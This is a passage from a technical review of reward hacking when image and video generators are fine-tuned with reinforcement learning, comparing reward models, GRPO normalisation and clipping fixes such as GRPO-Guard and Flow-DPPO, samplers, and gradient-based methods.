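In *DRM*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a reward model from an image generator. They argue that CLIP-style encoders learn mostly what an image contains, whereas a network that can generate good images must also represent composition and texture. They removed the last three layers of SD3.5-M, added a small scoring head, and trained the model on 1.4 million examples with the usual pairwise loss. Because they added noise to the training images, DRM can also score unfinished images.

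DRM, which has about 2 billion parameters, reached 74.0% accuracy on the HPSv3 test pairs. This is well above HPSv3 at a similar size and close to the 7-billion-parameter HPSv3. Much of DRM's accuracy came from the generator's pretraining. At a lower image resolution, the pretrained version reached 71.9% after one pass through the data, while a randomly initialised copy reached 63.0% after three.

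Zhang and colleagues then trained SD3.5-M with the same GRPO algorithm against three reward models:

| Training reward | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 1.01 | 16.76 | 8.95 |
| PickScore | 1.14 | 16.94 | 9.64 |
| HPSv3 | 1.15 | 16.90 | 9.71 |
| DRM | 1.14 | 16.95 | 10.07 |

The generator trained on DRM got a higher HPSv3 score than the one trained on HPSv3, so the HPSv3 run had not reached the highest HPSv3 score available to this generator. That run was limited by the optimisation, or simply the number of steps, rather than by the reward model's accuracy. Many comparisons between reward models may have this problem, since a reward that is easier to optimise can look better than one that agrees more closely with people.

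The DRM results don't show whether DRM prevents reward hacking. Zhang and colleagues used no human ratings, and their three evaluation scorers were trained on some of the same preference data as DRM. Using SD3.5-M as both the generator and the basis of the reward model could also give them the same blind spots, though nobody has tested this.

### Rewards that learn during training

All the rewards so far stay fixed while the generator changes, so the generator can move to images on which the reward model has had no training. One remedy is to keep training the reward model on the generator's latest images. Mao and colleagues do this with reference images from a stronger generator, Qwen-Image. When the generated images score higher on average than the references, their method treats this as a sign of hacking and updates the last two layers of PickScore's image encoder. The update minimises

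$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log R(x_{\mathrm{ref}})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1 - R(x_{\mathrm{gen}})\big)\big]$$

which raises the scores of reference images and lowers those of generated ones. This resembles the training of generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to fool a second network that is learning to detect its output.

The changing reward reduced the damage but did not remove it. Raters preferred the results to Flow-GRPO's at nearly the same PickScore. The generator won 72.6% of comparisons with untuned Stable Diffusion 3 on aesthetics but still lost on image quality. Mao and colleagues accept that some of PickScore's bias remains. A rule such as text-reading accuracy can't be trained this way, so for lettering they added a reward for similarity to the reference images. Accuracy matched Flow-GRPO's and the pictures looked much better, but their aesthetics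 were still slightly worse than the untuned model's.

Replacing PickScore with DINOv2, a vision network trained on images without preference labels, gave better results. The network stayed frozen, and a small classifier was trained on its features to distinguish reference images from generated ones. The features describe both the whole image and small patches, so the reward can respond to local texture as well as the overall scene. In human evaluations, the tuned generator beat the untuned one on all three measures, winning 72.4% of comparisons on aesthetics. Its PickScore rose only from 21.70 to 21.90, so a study that measured only PickScore would have missed most of the improvement.

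Two comparisons help explain this success. The adversarial version beat Flow-GRPO with a fixed reward for DINO similarity to the reference images in 66.3% of comparisons on quality and 75.2% on aesthetics, so the features alone were not enough. It also beat ordinary supervised training on the reference images more than 70% of the time on both measures, which suggests that the gain did not come merely from access to a stronger generator's pictures. But the reward measures resemblance to Qwen-Image's output, and the quality of those references may become the next limit. Mao and colleagues trained for about 1,000 steps, which leaves open what happens later.

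Su and colleagues tracked a changing reward long enough to see it fail. With their fixed reward and no other restraint on training, videos began to blur by step 15, developed grid patterns by step 24, and collapsed by step 100. Adding the generator's original training loss on real videos slowed the damage. By step 1,000 of one such run, the reward had risen from 0.636 to 0.742, while the share of videos with clear motion had fallen from 68% to 28%. The reward model was also scoring generated videos much higher than real ones.

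They then retrained the scoring part of the reward model throughout the run. It learned to score preferred real videos above both the generator's latest output and real videos with faults such as unsteady motion. The comparisons between real videos are meant to keep the reward model from learning only to detect generated footage.

Retraining the reward model did not prevent the familiar pattern of early improvement and late damage. At the lower of two learning rates, the share of videos with motion rose to 90% by step 300, then fell to 78% by step 400 and 19% by step 750. At the higher rate, it was 84% at step 350 and 17% at step 450. Smoothness and consistency scores rose as motion declined, because a nearly still video is very consistent.

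The full CoRe method also changes what the generator tries to do. In the failed runs, the generator pursued a fixed target score of 0.9, which it never reached, so the reward kept pushing at every step. CoRe instead uses the loss

$$L_{\mathrm{gap}} = \max\big(0,\ \ell_{\mathrm{real}} - \ell_{\mathrm{gen}}\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the reward model's raw score for a real or generated video of the same prompt. The push stops once the generated video scores as high as the real one, which happened on 44% of generator steps. In a controlled comparison of 100 further steps from the same checkpoint, the share of videos with motion fell to 57% with the fixed target but stayed at 69% with the relative one. Both versions kept updating the reward model, so this difference came from the generator's objective.

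CoRe also pulls the features of generated videos towards those of real ones. With this addition, Su and colleagues report that 87% of videos had motion at step 600 and that the average across six quality measures was 84.05, against 81.38 for the untuned generator. Image quality still fell, from 67.91 to 64.40. Two runs of this design in their appendix averaged only about 81.0 and 81.4 at the same step, so the evidence that CoRe raises the average is weaker than the evidence that it avoids collapse. The method hasn't had a comparable test on still images, and one of the failed runs collapsed only after step 600.

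### Rewards for a whole set of images

A changing reward can still favour one picture for each prompt. The lemma in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* does not apply to a reward that depends on a whole set of images. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) calculated such a reward, for fairness and diversity, on each batch of generated images and used it to update the generator.

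Suppose a generator can make only two images, with scores of 1 and 0.9. Maximising the average score means always making the first. Now subtract half the sum of the squared probabilities, which is largest when one image dominates:

$$p + 0.9\,(1-p) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(p^2 + (1-p)^2\big)$$

The best value of $p$, the probability of the first image, is 0.55. The effective reward for each image is its score minus its current probability. At $p = 0.55$ this is 0.45 for both images, so neither is worth making more often. Passaro and colleagues derive rewards of this type for several measures of diversity and of distance from the original generator. Their method matched the highest reward of baselines with a tuned KL penalty, with up to 29% more diversity and equal or less drift from the original generator. It addresses diversity collapse directly but doesn't correct a reward model that scores an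 ugly image too highly.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, dispense with preference scores altogether. Their reward is the negative of FID, the Fréchet distance between generated and real images. For a single feature it reduces to

$$(\mu_{\mathrm{gen}} - \mu_{\mathrm{real}})^2 + (\sigma_{\mathrm{gen}} - \sigma_{\mathrm{real}})^2$$

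where $\mu$ is the feature's mean and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. A generator that repeats one image has a standard deviation of zero, so it pays a penalty even if that image is perfectly typical.

FID normally needs about 50,000 images, and it gives one number for the whole set. To get a more frequent signal, Li and colleagues keep a pool of 5,000 generated images, replace 50 with new ones, and recalculate FID. All 50 new images receive the result as their reward. The current generator makes a new pool every ten training steps.

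They trained SiT, which generates images from ImageNet categories instead of written prompts, and used no KL penalty. With FID as the reward, FID improved from 8.30 to 5.77 after 450 steps. When they instead trained on ImageReward until it stopped rising, FID worsened to 34.26, and the images lost their variety and developed rainbow patterns. A generator trained on FID is expected to do well on FID, but a distance based on DINOv2 features also improved, from 230 to 165. Recall, which measures how much of the variety in real images the generator covers, fell from 0.753 to 0.726. The experiment suggests that a reward computed on a whole set of images can prevent severe collapse, though matching ImageNet photographs is a different goal from making pictures that people prefer.

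Even with this reward, FID eventually worsened. Training used 50 denoising steps per image to save computing time. At that setting, FID reached its best value of 7.57 after 100 training steps, then worsened to 8.24 by step 500. With the 250 denoising steps used for evaluation, FID was best at step 450 and then worsened slightly. Li and colleagues think the generator was adapting to the shorter denoising schedule. The distance that training was meant to reduce had itself started to rise, so this late worsening is not reward hacking.

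## Experiments that change the update rule and keep the reward

If the algorithm is partly responsible for reward hacking, changing the update rule should reduce the hacking even when the reward model stays the same. Most experiments that test this concern GRPO. Researchers have blamed how it divides by the group's standard deviation, how it clips updates, and the noise it adds while generating training images. Each explanation comes with a derivation and a fix, so experiments can test whether the fix works for the proposed reason.

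### Small gaps in score

Wang and colleagues published the argument about the standard deviation in August 2025. Suppose that four images for one prompt score 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303, and four for another score 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35. The gaps in the second group are fifty times larger, but GRPO gives both groups the same advantages, about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. It therefore updates the model equally strongly in both cases, even if a gap of 0.001 means nothing. Wang and colleagues call the result in the first group an illusory advantage.

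Let $\Delta r_i$ be an image's score minus the group's mean, and $\sigma_r$ the group's standard deviation. The advantage is $\Delta r_i/\sigma_r$, and because $\sigma_r$ is the same for the whole group, it comes out of the gradient as a common factor:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \frac{1}{\sigma_r}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \nabla_\theta\big(\rho_t^i\,\Delta r_i\big)\Big]$$

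In terms of exponential tilting, each update increases the pressure $\lambda$ by $\eta/\sigma_r$ instead of $\eta$. The two prompts in the example have reward standard deviations of 0.0011 and 0.056, so pressure builds about fifty times faster on the first.

This could get worse during training. As the images for a prompt grow more alike, the real differences in quality between them shrink, and so does $\sigma_r$. Dividing by $\sigma_r$ keeps the updates for that prompt at full size when they would otherwise shrink, and a growing share of what they reinforce may be the reward model's mistakes. Suppose a scorer has a slight bias towards darker images, which adds a spread of 0.001 to the scores. When differences in real quality add a spread of 0.05, the bias accounts for 0.04% of the variance. Once they add only 0.001, the bias accounts for half, and the generator's images keep getting darker.

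However, the spread of scores doesn't have to shrink. In the three-image example, the variance of the proxy reward quadruples by $\lambda = 3.5$, because the exploits bring in a new, higher score. Dividing by the standard deviation would then halve the speed at which pressure builds, just as the exploits are spreading. The division also changes only the size of a prompt's contribution, not its direction. Optimisers such as Adam, which are standard in this kind of training, already rescale gradients, so they would largely cancel the effect of a fall in $\sigma_r$ across all prompts. The remaining effect is a shift of effort towards prompts for which the reward model gives the images similar scores.

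Liu and colleagues' survey of GRPO methods describes another method, Pro-GRPO, which is based on nearly the opposite diagnosis, that clustered scores leave almost no gradient. The GRPO formula doesn't support this, because dividing by the standard deviation gives the advantages a standard deviation of 1 however tightly the scores cluster. The gradient would vanish only if the scores were identical, or if the code added a constant to the denominator that was large compared with the gaps between scores.

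### What happens with win rates

Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO on 5,000 prompts, making eight images per prompt from the same starting noise. In these runs, the images collapsed near step 160 with HPSv2 as the reward and darkened more gradually with UnifiedReward. Wang and colleagues note that HPSv2 scores varied less within groups and take the earlier collapse as support for their explanation. But HPSv2 scores for this generator are around 0.3 and UnifiedReward scores are around 3, so part of the difference in spread may just reflect the scales of the two scores, which don't affect the advantages.

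Their repair, Pref-GRPO, shows the reward model two images at a time. An image's reward is its win rate, the share of the other images in the group that it beats:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbb{1}(x^i \succ x^j)$$

The algorithm then normalises the win rates as it would normalise scores. The main benchmark, UniGenBench, has 600 prompts with specific points to check, and Gemini-2.5-Pro judges whether each image satisfies them. On 400 test judgments, Gemini agreed with the majority of five human annotators 83% of the time.

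| Reward used in training | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 | 1.27 |
| HPSv2 | 58.77 | 59.31 | 22.62 | 1.34 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP | 61.81 | 64.85 | 22.61 | 1.30 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 | 1.38 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 | 1.39 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 | 1.44 |

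UniGenBench mostly measures how well images follow the prompt, so it is a poor test for garish or dark pictures. It does show some of the damage in the HPSv2 run, where the score for following a requested style fell from 83.90 to 75.20. PickScore and ImageReward show none of it and rate the HPSv2-trained generator above the untuned one. Either the evaluated checkpoint came from before the collapse or these scorers don't detect it.

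The gain from 63.62 to 69.46 on UniGenBench combines the switch to win rates with a switch to another reward model, UnifiedReward-Think. As a control, in the fifth row of the table, Wang and colleagues kept UnifiedReward, compared its scores within each group, and trained on the win rates. This raised the score by 0.70 points, and switching to UnifiedReward-Think added the other 5.14. Most of the measured improvement therefore supports the reward-ceiling view.

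Judging by the images, the algorithm plays a larger role. Wang and colleagues report that training on win rates computed from UnifiedReward scores substantially reduced the drift toward dark images, even though the reward model ranked any set of images exactly as before. This is evidence that the update rule matters, although it rests on looking at samples.

It doesn't support their explanation, though. Four different scores always produce win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which normalise to −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. These are the same advantages as in the original example, so win rates magnify gaps of 0.001 just as much. They make a difference only when the scores are unevenly spaced:

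| Score | Advantage from scores | Advantage from win rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.300 | −0.62 | −1.34 |
| 0.301 | −0.58 | −0.45 |
| 0.302 | −0.53 | 0.45 |
| 0.350 | 1.73 | 1.34 |

The tiny gaps among the lower three images now matter far more than before, and the outlier matters less. In a group of eight, a single outlier's advantage can reach 2.65 when computed from scores but only 1.53 when computed from win rates. An exploit may well be such an outlier when it first appears in a group of ordinary images. That would explain why win rates helped, but nobody has tested this explanation directly.

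If this explanation is right, win rates delay hacking but don't prevent it. An exploit that outscores every other image still wins every comparison, so it spreads, only more slowly. Removing the standard deviation is a more direct test of the original argument. When He and colleagues tried this with a lettering reward, they recovered only about 13% of the lost HPSv3 score.

The magnification would be nearly harmless if the reward were accurate. A gap of 0.001 would be a small real improvement, and the algorithm would waste effort on prompts with little left to gain, but it wouldn't make their images worse. Random mistakes also do limited damage. When Wang and colleagues reversed 10% of the pairwise outcomes at random, Pref-GRPO's UniGenBench score fell only from 69.46 to 67.92. The magnification can cause hacking only if the reward model is wrong in a consistent direction.

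### Why clipping leaves high scores alone

*GRPO-Guard*, published in October 2025, attributes reward hacking to a failure of clipping, which is supposed to stop an update once it has changed the probability of a denoising step too much. The paper argues that in flow models, clipping hardly ever stops the updates towards high-scoring images.

The argument starts from the probability ratio $\rho$. Under the old weights, the next point in denoising is $x = \mu_{\mathrm{old}} + s\epsilon$, where $\mu_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the predicted average, $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise, and $s = \sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}$ is the size of the noise. After an update the average moves to $\mu_\theta$. Let $d = \lVert\mu_\theta - \mu_{\mathrm{old}}\rVert/s$ be the size of that move, measured in units of noise. Then

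$$\log\rho = \frac{\lVert x-\mu_{\mathrm{old}}\rVert^2 - \lVert x-\mu_\theta\rVert^2}{2s^2} = d\,z - \frac{d^2}{2}$$

where $z$ is the noise in the direction of the move, a standard Gaussian. The average of $\log\rho$ is $-d^2/2$, which is negative whichever way the generator moves. *GRPO-Guard* reports that the measured ratios do sit to the left, with a mean below 1.

However, a negative average of $\log\rho$ doesn't imply that the average of $\rho$ is below 1. *Optimizing Stochastic Policy Geometry for Few-Step Flow Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the distribution of $\log\rho$ for a fixed update as Gaussian with mean $-d^2/2$ and variance $d^2$. The average of $\rho$ is then $\exp(-d^2/2 + d^2/2) = 1$, because a few large ratios balance the many below 1. The Gaussian formula therefore can't explain why the measured mean is lower.

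The likely cause is a detail of the code. According to *λ-Controlled GRPO* (2026), practical versions of Flow-GRPO average the log-probability over all the numbers that make up an image, instead of adding them. If there are $D$ numbers, the log ratio shrinks by a factor of $D$:

$$\log\bar\rho = \frac{1}{D}\Big(d\,z - \frac{d^2}{2}\Big), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\bar\rho] = \exp\Big(-\frac{d^2}{2D}\Big(1-\frac{1}{D}\Big)\Big) < 1$$

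All the ratios are now so close to 1 that the rare large ones no longer make up for the rest, and the mean falls below 1.

Averaging also changes how much a given clip range allows. These generators work on a compressed version of the image, which for a 512-pixel picture in SD3.5-M contains 65,536 numbers. *GRPO-Guard* gives Flow-GRPO's clip range as 0.0001. For the averaged ratio to reach 1.0001, the exact log ratio must reach $0.0001 \times 65{,}536 = 6.55$, which makes the denoising step about 700 times more likely. The usual clip range for language models stops an update after a 20% increase in likelihood.

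*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, describes a close parallel in language models, a method called GSPO that averages over the tokens of an answer. GSPO's published clip range is on the order of 0.0001, roughly a thousand times tighter than the usual 0.2. For an answer of 500 tokens, that range allows the probability of the whole answer to change by about 5%. The same range allows a far larger change for an image, because the average runs over tens of thousands of terms.

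The formula also shows that the clipping becomes lopsided. With this range and image size, an averaged ratio passes the upper limit only if $z$ exceeds $6.55/d + d/2$, which is at least 3.6 for every value of $d$. At most about one ratio in 7,000 therefore passes the upper limit, because a small move changes the ratio too little and a large move shifts the whole distribution downward. By contrast, about 99% of ratios fall below the lower limit at $d = 6.55$.

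This calculation assumes that the noise and the update are independent. In training they aren't quite, because updates move the generator towards the noise samples that produced high-scoring images, which raises their ratios. But the measurements in *GRPO-Guard* are much like the calculated results. In Flow-GRPO, no ratios passed the upper limit at any denoising step, while many fell below the lower limit at the last step measured.

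Only the upper clipping limit can stop updates towards high-scoring images, and it does not stop them. If the high scores come from exploits, clipping does not slow the generator's move towards those exploits.

Even a working clip would have a limited effect, because it measures change from the weights that generated the current batch rather than from the reference model. Many small updates within the clip range can still add up to a large drift from the reference model.

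### Repairing the clip

The repair in *GRPO-Guard* adds the missing $d^2/2$ back to the log ratio, then multiplies the result by the size of the noise:

$$\log\hat\rho = \sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}\,\Big(\log\rho + \frac{\lVert\mu_\theta-\mu_{\mathrm{old}}\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2\Delta t}\Big)$$

The first change centres the ratios near 1, and the second makes their spread more similar across denoising steps. The method also weights each step by $1/\Delta t$ to keep a few steps from dominating the update.

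The main experiments used no KL penalty. The paper measures damage with a "gold score", the average of three held-out scores (HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward), each divided by the untuned generator's score. A value of 1.00 means no change.

| Generator and algorithm | Training reward | Training step | Proxy reward, original | Proxy reward, repaired | Gold score, original | Gold score, repaired |
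|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M, Flow-GRPO | GenEval | 1,860 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SD3.5-M, Flow-GRPO | Lettering | 480 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| SD3.5-M, Flow-GRPO | PickScore | 1,020 | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev, DanceGRPO | GenEval | 1,260 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX.1-dev, DanceGRPO | Lettering | 540 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

These results are some of the best evidence that the algorithm is partly responsible. The repaired runs used the same reward as the unrepaired ones and reached almost the same proxy reward, so slower learning can't explain why they did less damage. On lettering, the repair removed nearly all of the decline. On GenEval with SD3.5-M, it recovered only about a third, and the generator still ended 11% below its untuned score. As far as these scores can be trusted, that run still counts as reward hacking under the strict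 definition.

The PickScore run again shows that related scorers can miss defects in the images. Without the repair, its gold score rose, but the paper shows nearly identical faces from different random seeds and bodies with distorted proportions. The repaired version kept more varied faces and more realistic bodies.

The *GRPO-Guard* supplement also reports that human evaluators judged 100 pairs of images for both GenEval and lettering, and clearly favoured the repaired generators on image quality and overall quality. They compared the repaired method with the original one, not with the untuned generator, so their judgements confirm that the repair reduces the damage but can't show that it removes it.

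The runs also differed in learning rate and clip range, which makes the cause less certain. On SD3.5-M, the original method used a learning rate of 0.0003 and the repaired one used 0.0001. The clip range went from 0.0001 to 0.000002 in most runs, though the two ranges apply to differently scaled ratios. If the original range was too wide, narrowing it and lowering the learning rate might give much of the same benefit without changing the ratio. The paper's ablations don't include that comparison. They do show that, on lettering, restoring the mean alone clearly reduced the fall in the gold score. Evening out the spread reduced it further but slightly slowed the rise in the proxy reward.

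Ping, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-DPPO*, argue that centring the ratio treats a symptom. Each ratio depends on one random draw of noise, so it poorly measures how far the generator has moved. When the KL divergence between old and new weights is 0.5, the log ratio has a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The same change in the generator can therefore make one image's denoising step look much more likely and another's much less likely. For Gaussian steps, the algorithm can calculate the divergence exactly from numbers it already has. Their method blocks an update only if the divergence is over a threshold and the update would increase it.

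They also reran the earlier methods side by side and found that the fix from *GRPO-Guard* did not work on every generator. The table gives results from training on several rewards at once. The PickScore column uses prompts from outside the training set, and drift is the KL divergence from the reference model, in thousandths.

| Generator | Method | PickScore | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M | Untuned | 19.99 | – |
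| SD3.5-M | Flow-GRPO | 22.07 | 3.81 |
| SD3.5-M | GRPO-Guard | 22.32 | 3.33 |
| SD3.5-M | Flow-DPPO | 22.58 | 2.49 |
| FLUX2-klein-base-9B | Untuned | 20.05 | – |
| FLUX2-klein-base-9B | Flow-GRPO | 22.62 | 0.79 |
| FLUX2-klein-base-9B | GRPO-Guard | 21.99 | 1.01 |
| FLUX2-klein-base-9B | Flow-DPPO | 22.90 | 0.49 |

On the FLUX2 generator, GRPO-Guard drifted further than the method it was meant to fix and scored lower. Ping and colleagues were comparing GRPO-Guard with their own method, so their settings may not have suited it, but the result is still evidence against GRPO-Guard being a general solution.

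The runs with a single reward bear more directly on timing. When GenEval2, a newer benchmark for following prompts, was the only reward, scores for images from the outside prompts rose at first and then fell under every method. Flow-DPPO's better limit on each update made this late decline smaller but did not prevent it.

*GRPO-Guard* acknowledges that its fix can't eliminate hacking that comes from the reward model, and suggests larger reward models, as in RewardDance, as the next step. Badly restrained updates could make training unstable under any reward, even a perfect one. But the score can keep rising while the images get worse only if the reward model scores those images incorrectly.

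### Damage at particular denoising steps

The clipping fault varies between denoising steps because the noise level varies. Flow-GRPO sets $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, where $a$ controls the overall noise level, so $\sigma_t$ is $3a$ at $t = 0.9$, near the start of denoising, and $a/3$ at $t = 0.1$, near the end. If the steps are the same length and an update changes the predicted velocity equally at both times, $d$ is nine times larger near the end and the average log ratio is 81 times more negative. A single clip range is therefore much too loose for the early steps and cuts off many updates at the late ones.

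*GRPO-Guard* found that gradient size in Flow-GRPO also varied about twentyfold between denoising steps, with the largest gradients at the low-noise end. After the repair, it varied about 2.5-fold.

*Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* predicted the finished image from each intermediate state, scored the prediction with PickScore, and measured how much each step changed the score. On 256 GenEval prompts, the early steps changed the score most, but other steps have the largest gradients. Flow-GRPO may therefore update most strongly the steps that control texture and fine detail, although composition offers more room to raise the reward. This would help explain why so many exploits involve surface qualities, but nobody has shown that moving the updates to earlier steps changes which exploits appear.

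Flow-GRPO also gives every denoising step the same advantage. If an image starts with an object in the wrong colour, corrects it later and scores well, Flow-GRPO reinforces the early mistake along with the correction. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* instead credits each step with the change in predicted reward that it caused. These changes add up to the total improvement, so the method still optimises the same final score. It learns faster than Flow-GRPO, but that doesn't protect against hacking when the score is flawed.

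TempFlow-GRPO also tries to balance the steps, by reducing the weight of low-noise ones. In the ablations from *GRPO-Guard*, this weighting made the lettering reward rise much faster, but the gold score began to fall much earlier. *GRPO-Guard* attributes the early fall to updates that still concentrate on certain steps. The gold score could also have fallen earlier simply because the model learned faster. Comparing the runs at equal proxy reward would help separate the two explanations.

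*GRPO-Guard* examined the finished image that a hacked generator predicted at each stage of denoising, and found damage throughout. The early predictions were too simple, such as a dog and a table with nothing around them, and the layout seemed fixed too soon. In the late stages, the generator no longer refined details well, and noise and artefacts remained in the finished picture. The paper links this damage to the missing upper clip at every step. But Flow-GRPO also gives every step the same advantage, so a bad reward would affect all of them even if the clipping worked.

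### Noise in the training images

Flow-GRPO corrects for the noise it adds, but the correction is exact only for infinitely small denoising steps. Training uses few, large steps to save time, and *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* (Wang and Yu, 2025) showed that the resulting images have too much noise.

Let $u = t - \Delta t$ be the time after a step. The image should then contain noise of size $u$. What the sampler actually produces is

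$$\text{noise} = \sqrt{\Big(u - \frac{\sigma_t^2\Delta t}{2t}\Big)^2 + \sigma_t^2\Delta t}\ \ge\ u$$

where the first part is the noise that the generator predicts is still in the image, and the second is the fresh noise. At the final step $u$ is zero, so the image should be clean. With ten equal steps and $a = 0.7$, the formula leaves noise of size 0.08, on a scale where pure noise has size 1. With six steps and $a = 0.9$, it leaves 0.18.

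The reward model scores these noisy images. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* points out that reward models are trained on clean images, so the noise weakens their signal. A reward model that gives high scores to rich texture might also mistake noise for detail. But every image in a group has about the same amount of noise, so the amount can't determine which one scores highest. To cause hacking, the noise would have to raise the scores of certain kinds of image more than others, for example those whose textures blend with it.

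Wang and Yu replaced the sampler with one that mixes old and new noise in fixed proportions:

$$x_u = (1-u)\,\hat x_0 + u\cos\!\Big(\frac{\eta\pi}{2}\Big)\hat x_1 + u\sin\!\Big(\frac{\eta\pi}{2}\Big)\epsilon$$

Here $\hat x_0$ and $\hat x_1$ are the predicted image and noise, and $\eta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the noise is fresh. The squares of the sine and cosine add up to 1, so the total noise is always $u$ and the final image is clean.

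Training with the new sampler, Flow-CPS, usually reached a higher reward. PickScore for FLUX.1-dev rose from 22.06 to 24.25, against 23.90 with the old sampler, and lettering accuracy for SD3.5-M reached 0.975 instead of 0.966. On GenEval, both samplers ended at 0.97, but Flow-CPS reached that score sooner. Wang and Yu also changed the formula for the log-probability, because their method didn't converge with the original one. When they made the same change to Flow-GRPO, it learned faster at first but ended at about the same level, so the formula probably doesn't explain the higher final rewards.

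These results show better optimisation but don't show less hacking, because the reported score is the one that training maximised. Wang and Yu write that a higher reward doesn't necessarily mean a better image, and that the optimised images often have excessive detail, which can be a way to "hack" the reward model. In their samples, training on PickScore tended to add texture, and training on HPSv2 tended to strengthen fine detail, light and shadow.

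Those images came from training with clean samples, so leftover noise can't be the main reason for the extra detail. The reward models evidently give more detailed images higher scores even without that noise. On GenEval, Wang and Yu found that leaving out the KL penalty led to serious degradation or collapse with both samplers. In their conclusion, they list reward hacking among the unsolved problems of GRPO methods for flow models.

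The comparison by Ping and colleagues doesn't show a consistent benefit either. On SD3.5-M, Flow-CPS reached a higher GenEval2 score than Flow-GRPO (44.6 against 39.9). On the outside prompts, its PickScore was almost the same (22.08 against 22.07) and its HPSv2 score was slightly lower (0.343 against 0.349). On the FLUX2 generator, Flow-CPS did slightly better on both.

Excess noise, unlike the faults in normalisation and clipping, could misdirect training even with a perfect reward model. The finished generator samples without added noise, so its images differ from the ones that earned the rewards. Training would favour images that look good with the noise added, and these might look too smooth or too sharp without it. Li and colleagues saw a mild mismatch of this kind when they trained with 50 denoising steps and tested with 250.

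## Whether other ways of optimising exploit the same reward

Researchers have optimised for the same reward models' scores using several methods that have neither GRPO's normalisation nor its clipping, and some of these methods don't train the generator. If they spoil the images in the same way as GRPO, the reward model is the more likely cause, because the faults in GRPO's normalisation and clipping can't affect them.

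### Following the reward's gradient

DRaFT and ReFL use the reward model's gradient, which shows how a change to each pixel would affect the score. Tiny changes across many pixels can add up. A 512-pixel square colour image contains 786,432 numbers. Suppose they run from 0 to 1, and the score has an average slope of 0.001 for each. Shifting each number by 0.002 in its favourable direction would raise the score by about 1.6, although each shift is smaller than one brightness level on an ordinary screen. A policy-gradient method is less likely to find such a pattern because it uses only the scores of images the generator happens to make.

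An image altered in this way to fool a network is an adversarial example. Clark and colleagues deliberately made some by training Stable Diffusion to produce animals that an image classifier would label as cats. The bears, dogs and mice mostly kept their shapes but gained cat-like textures. The changes were visible, but they exploited a known weakness of such classifiers, which rely heavily on texture.

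*Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* compared gradient methods with a policy gradient in 2024. The researchers used each method to train Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward with the same 1.5 million prompts, generally until the reward levelled off. Human raters then compared the results.

| Training method | ImageReward | Aesthetic Score | Human preference rank |
|---|---|---|---|
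| None (untuned) | 0.170 | 5.783 | – |
| ReFL | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 |
| DRaFT | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 |
| Reward-weighted training | 0.438 | 5.821 | 2 |
| Policy gradient | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 |

According to the paper, ReFL and DRaFT often produced over-detailed images with high-frequency noise. ReFL raised the ImageReward score much more than the other methods, so people may have ranked its images low only because it optimised the reward harder. DRaFT is the fairer comparison, because it reached nearly the same ImageReward score as the policy gradient. People still ranked DRaFT's images below the policy gradient's, and its Aesthetic Score fell below the untuned generator's.

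This supports the view that gradient methods are more prone to hacking. However, the policy-gradient run also included the generator's original training loss to limit over-optimisation, which may explain part of the difference.

### Smoothing the reward

*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* treats reward hacking as a kind of adversarial attack. Its hypothesis is that a reward model is least reliable where its score changes abruptly. A narrow peak is more likely to be a quirk of the network than a quality people value. The method therefore replaces an image's score with the lowest score nearby:

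$$\tilde r(x) = \min_{\lVert\delta\rVert<\rho} r(x+\delta) \approx r(x) - \rho\,\lVert\nabla r(x)\rVert$$

Under this approximation, which holds for small $\rho$, smoothing lowers an image's score more where the reward is steeper. Suppose one image scores 0.30 where the slope is 1, and another scores 0.32 where the slope is 5. With $\rho = 0.01$, their smoothed scores are 0.29 and 0.27, so the first image now ranks higher.

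The full method also perturbs the generator's weights. At each training step, it finds the small change that would lower the reward most, makes images with the changed weights, and uses the resulting gradient to update the original weights. The paper added both kinds of smoothing to four gradient methods and trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2. AlignProp and DRTune are closely related to DRaFT and ReFL. Each cell below gives the score without smoothing, then the score with it.

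| Method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 24.02 | 21.02 | −0.147 |
| DRaFT-LV | 25.59 / 26.67 | 20.96 / 21.12 | −0.062 / 0.035 |
| AlignProp | 25.12 / 29.59 | 20.98 / 21.51 | −0.033 / 0.268 |
| ReFL | 31.08 / 31.67 | 21.57 / 21.70 | 0.536 / 0.671 |
| DRTune | 30.63 / 31.16 | 21.34 / 21.52 | 0.477 / 0.540 |

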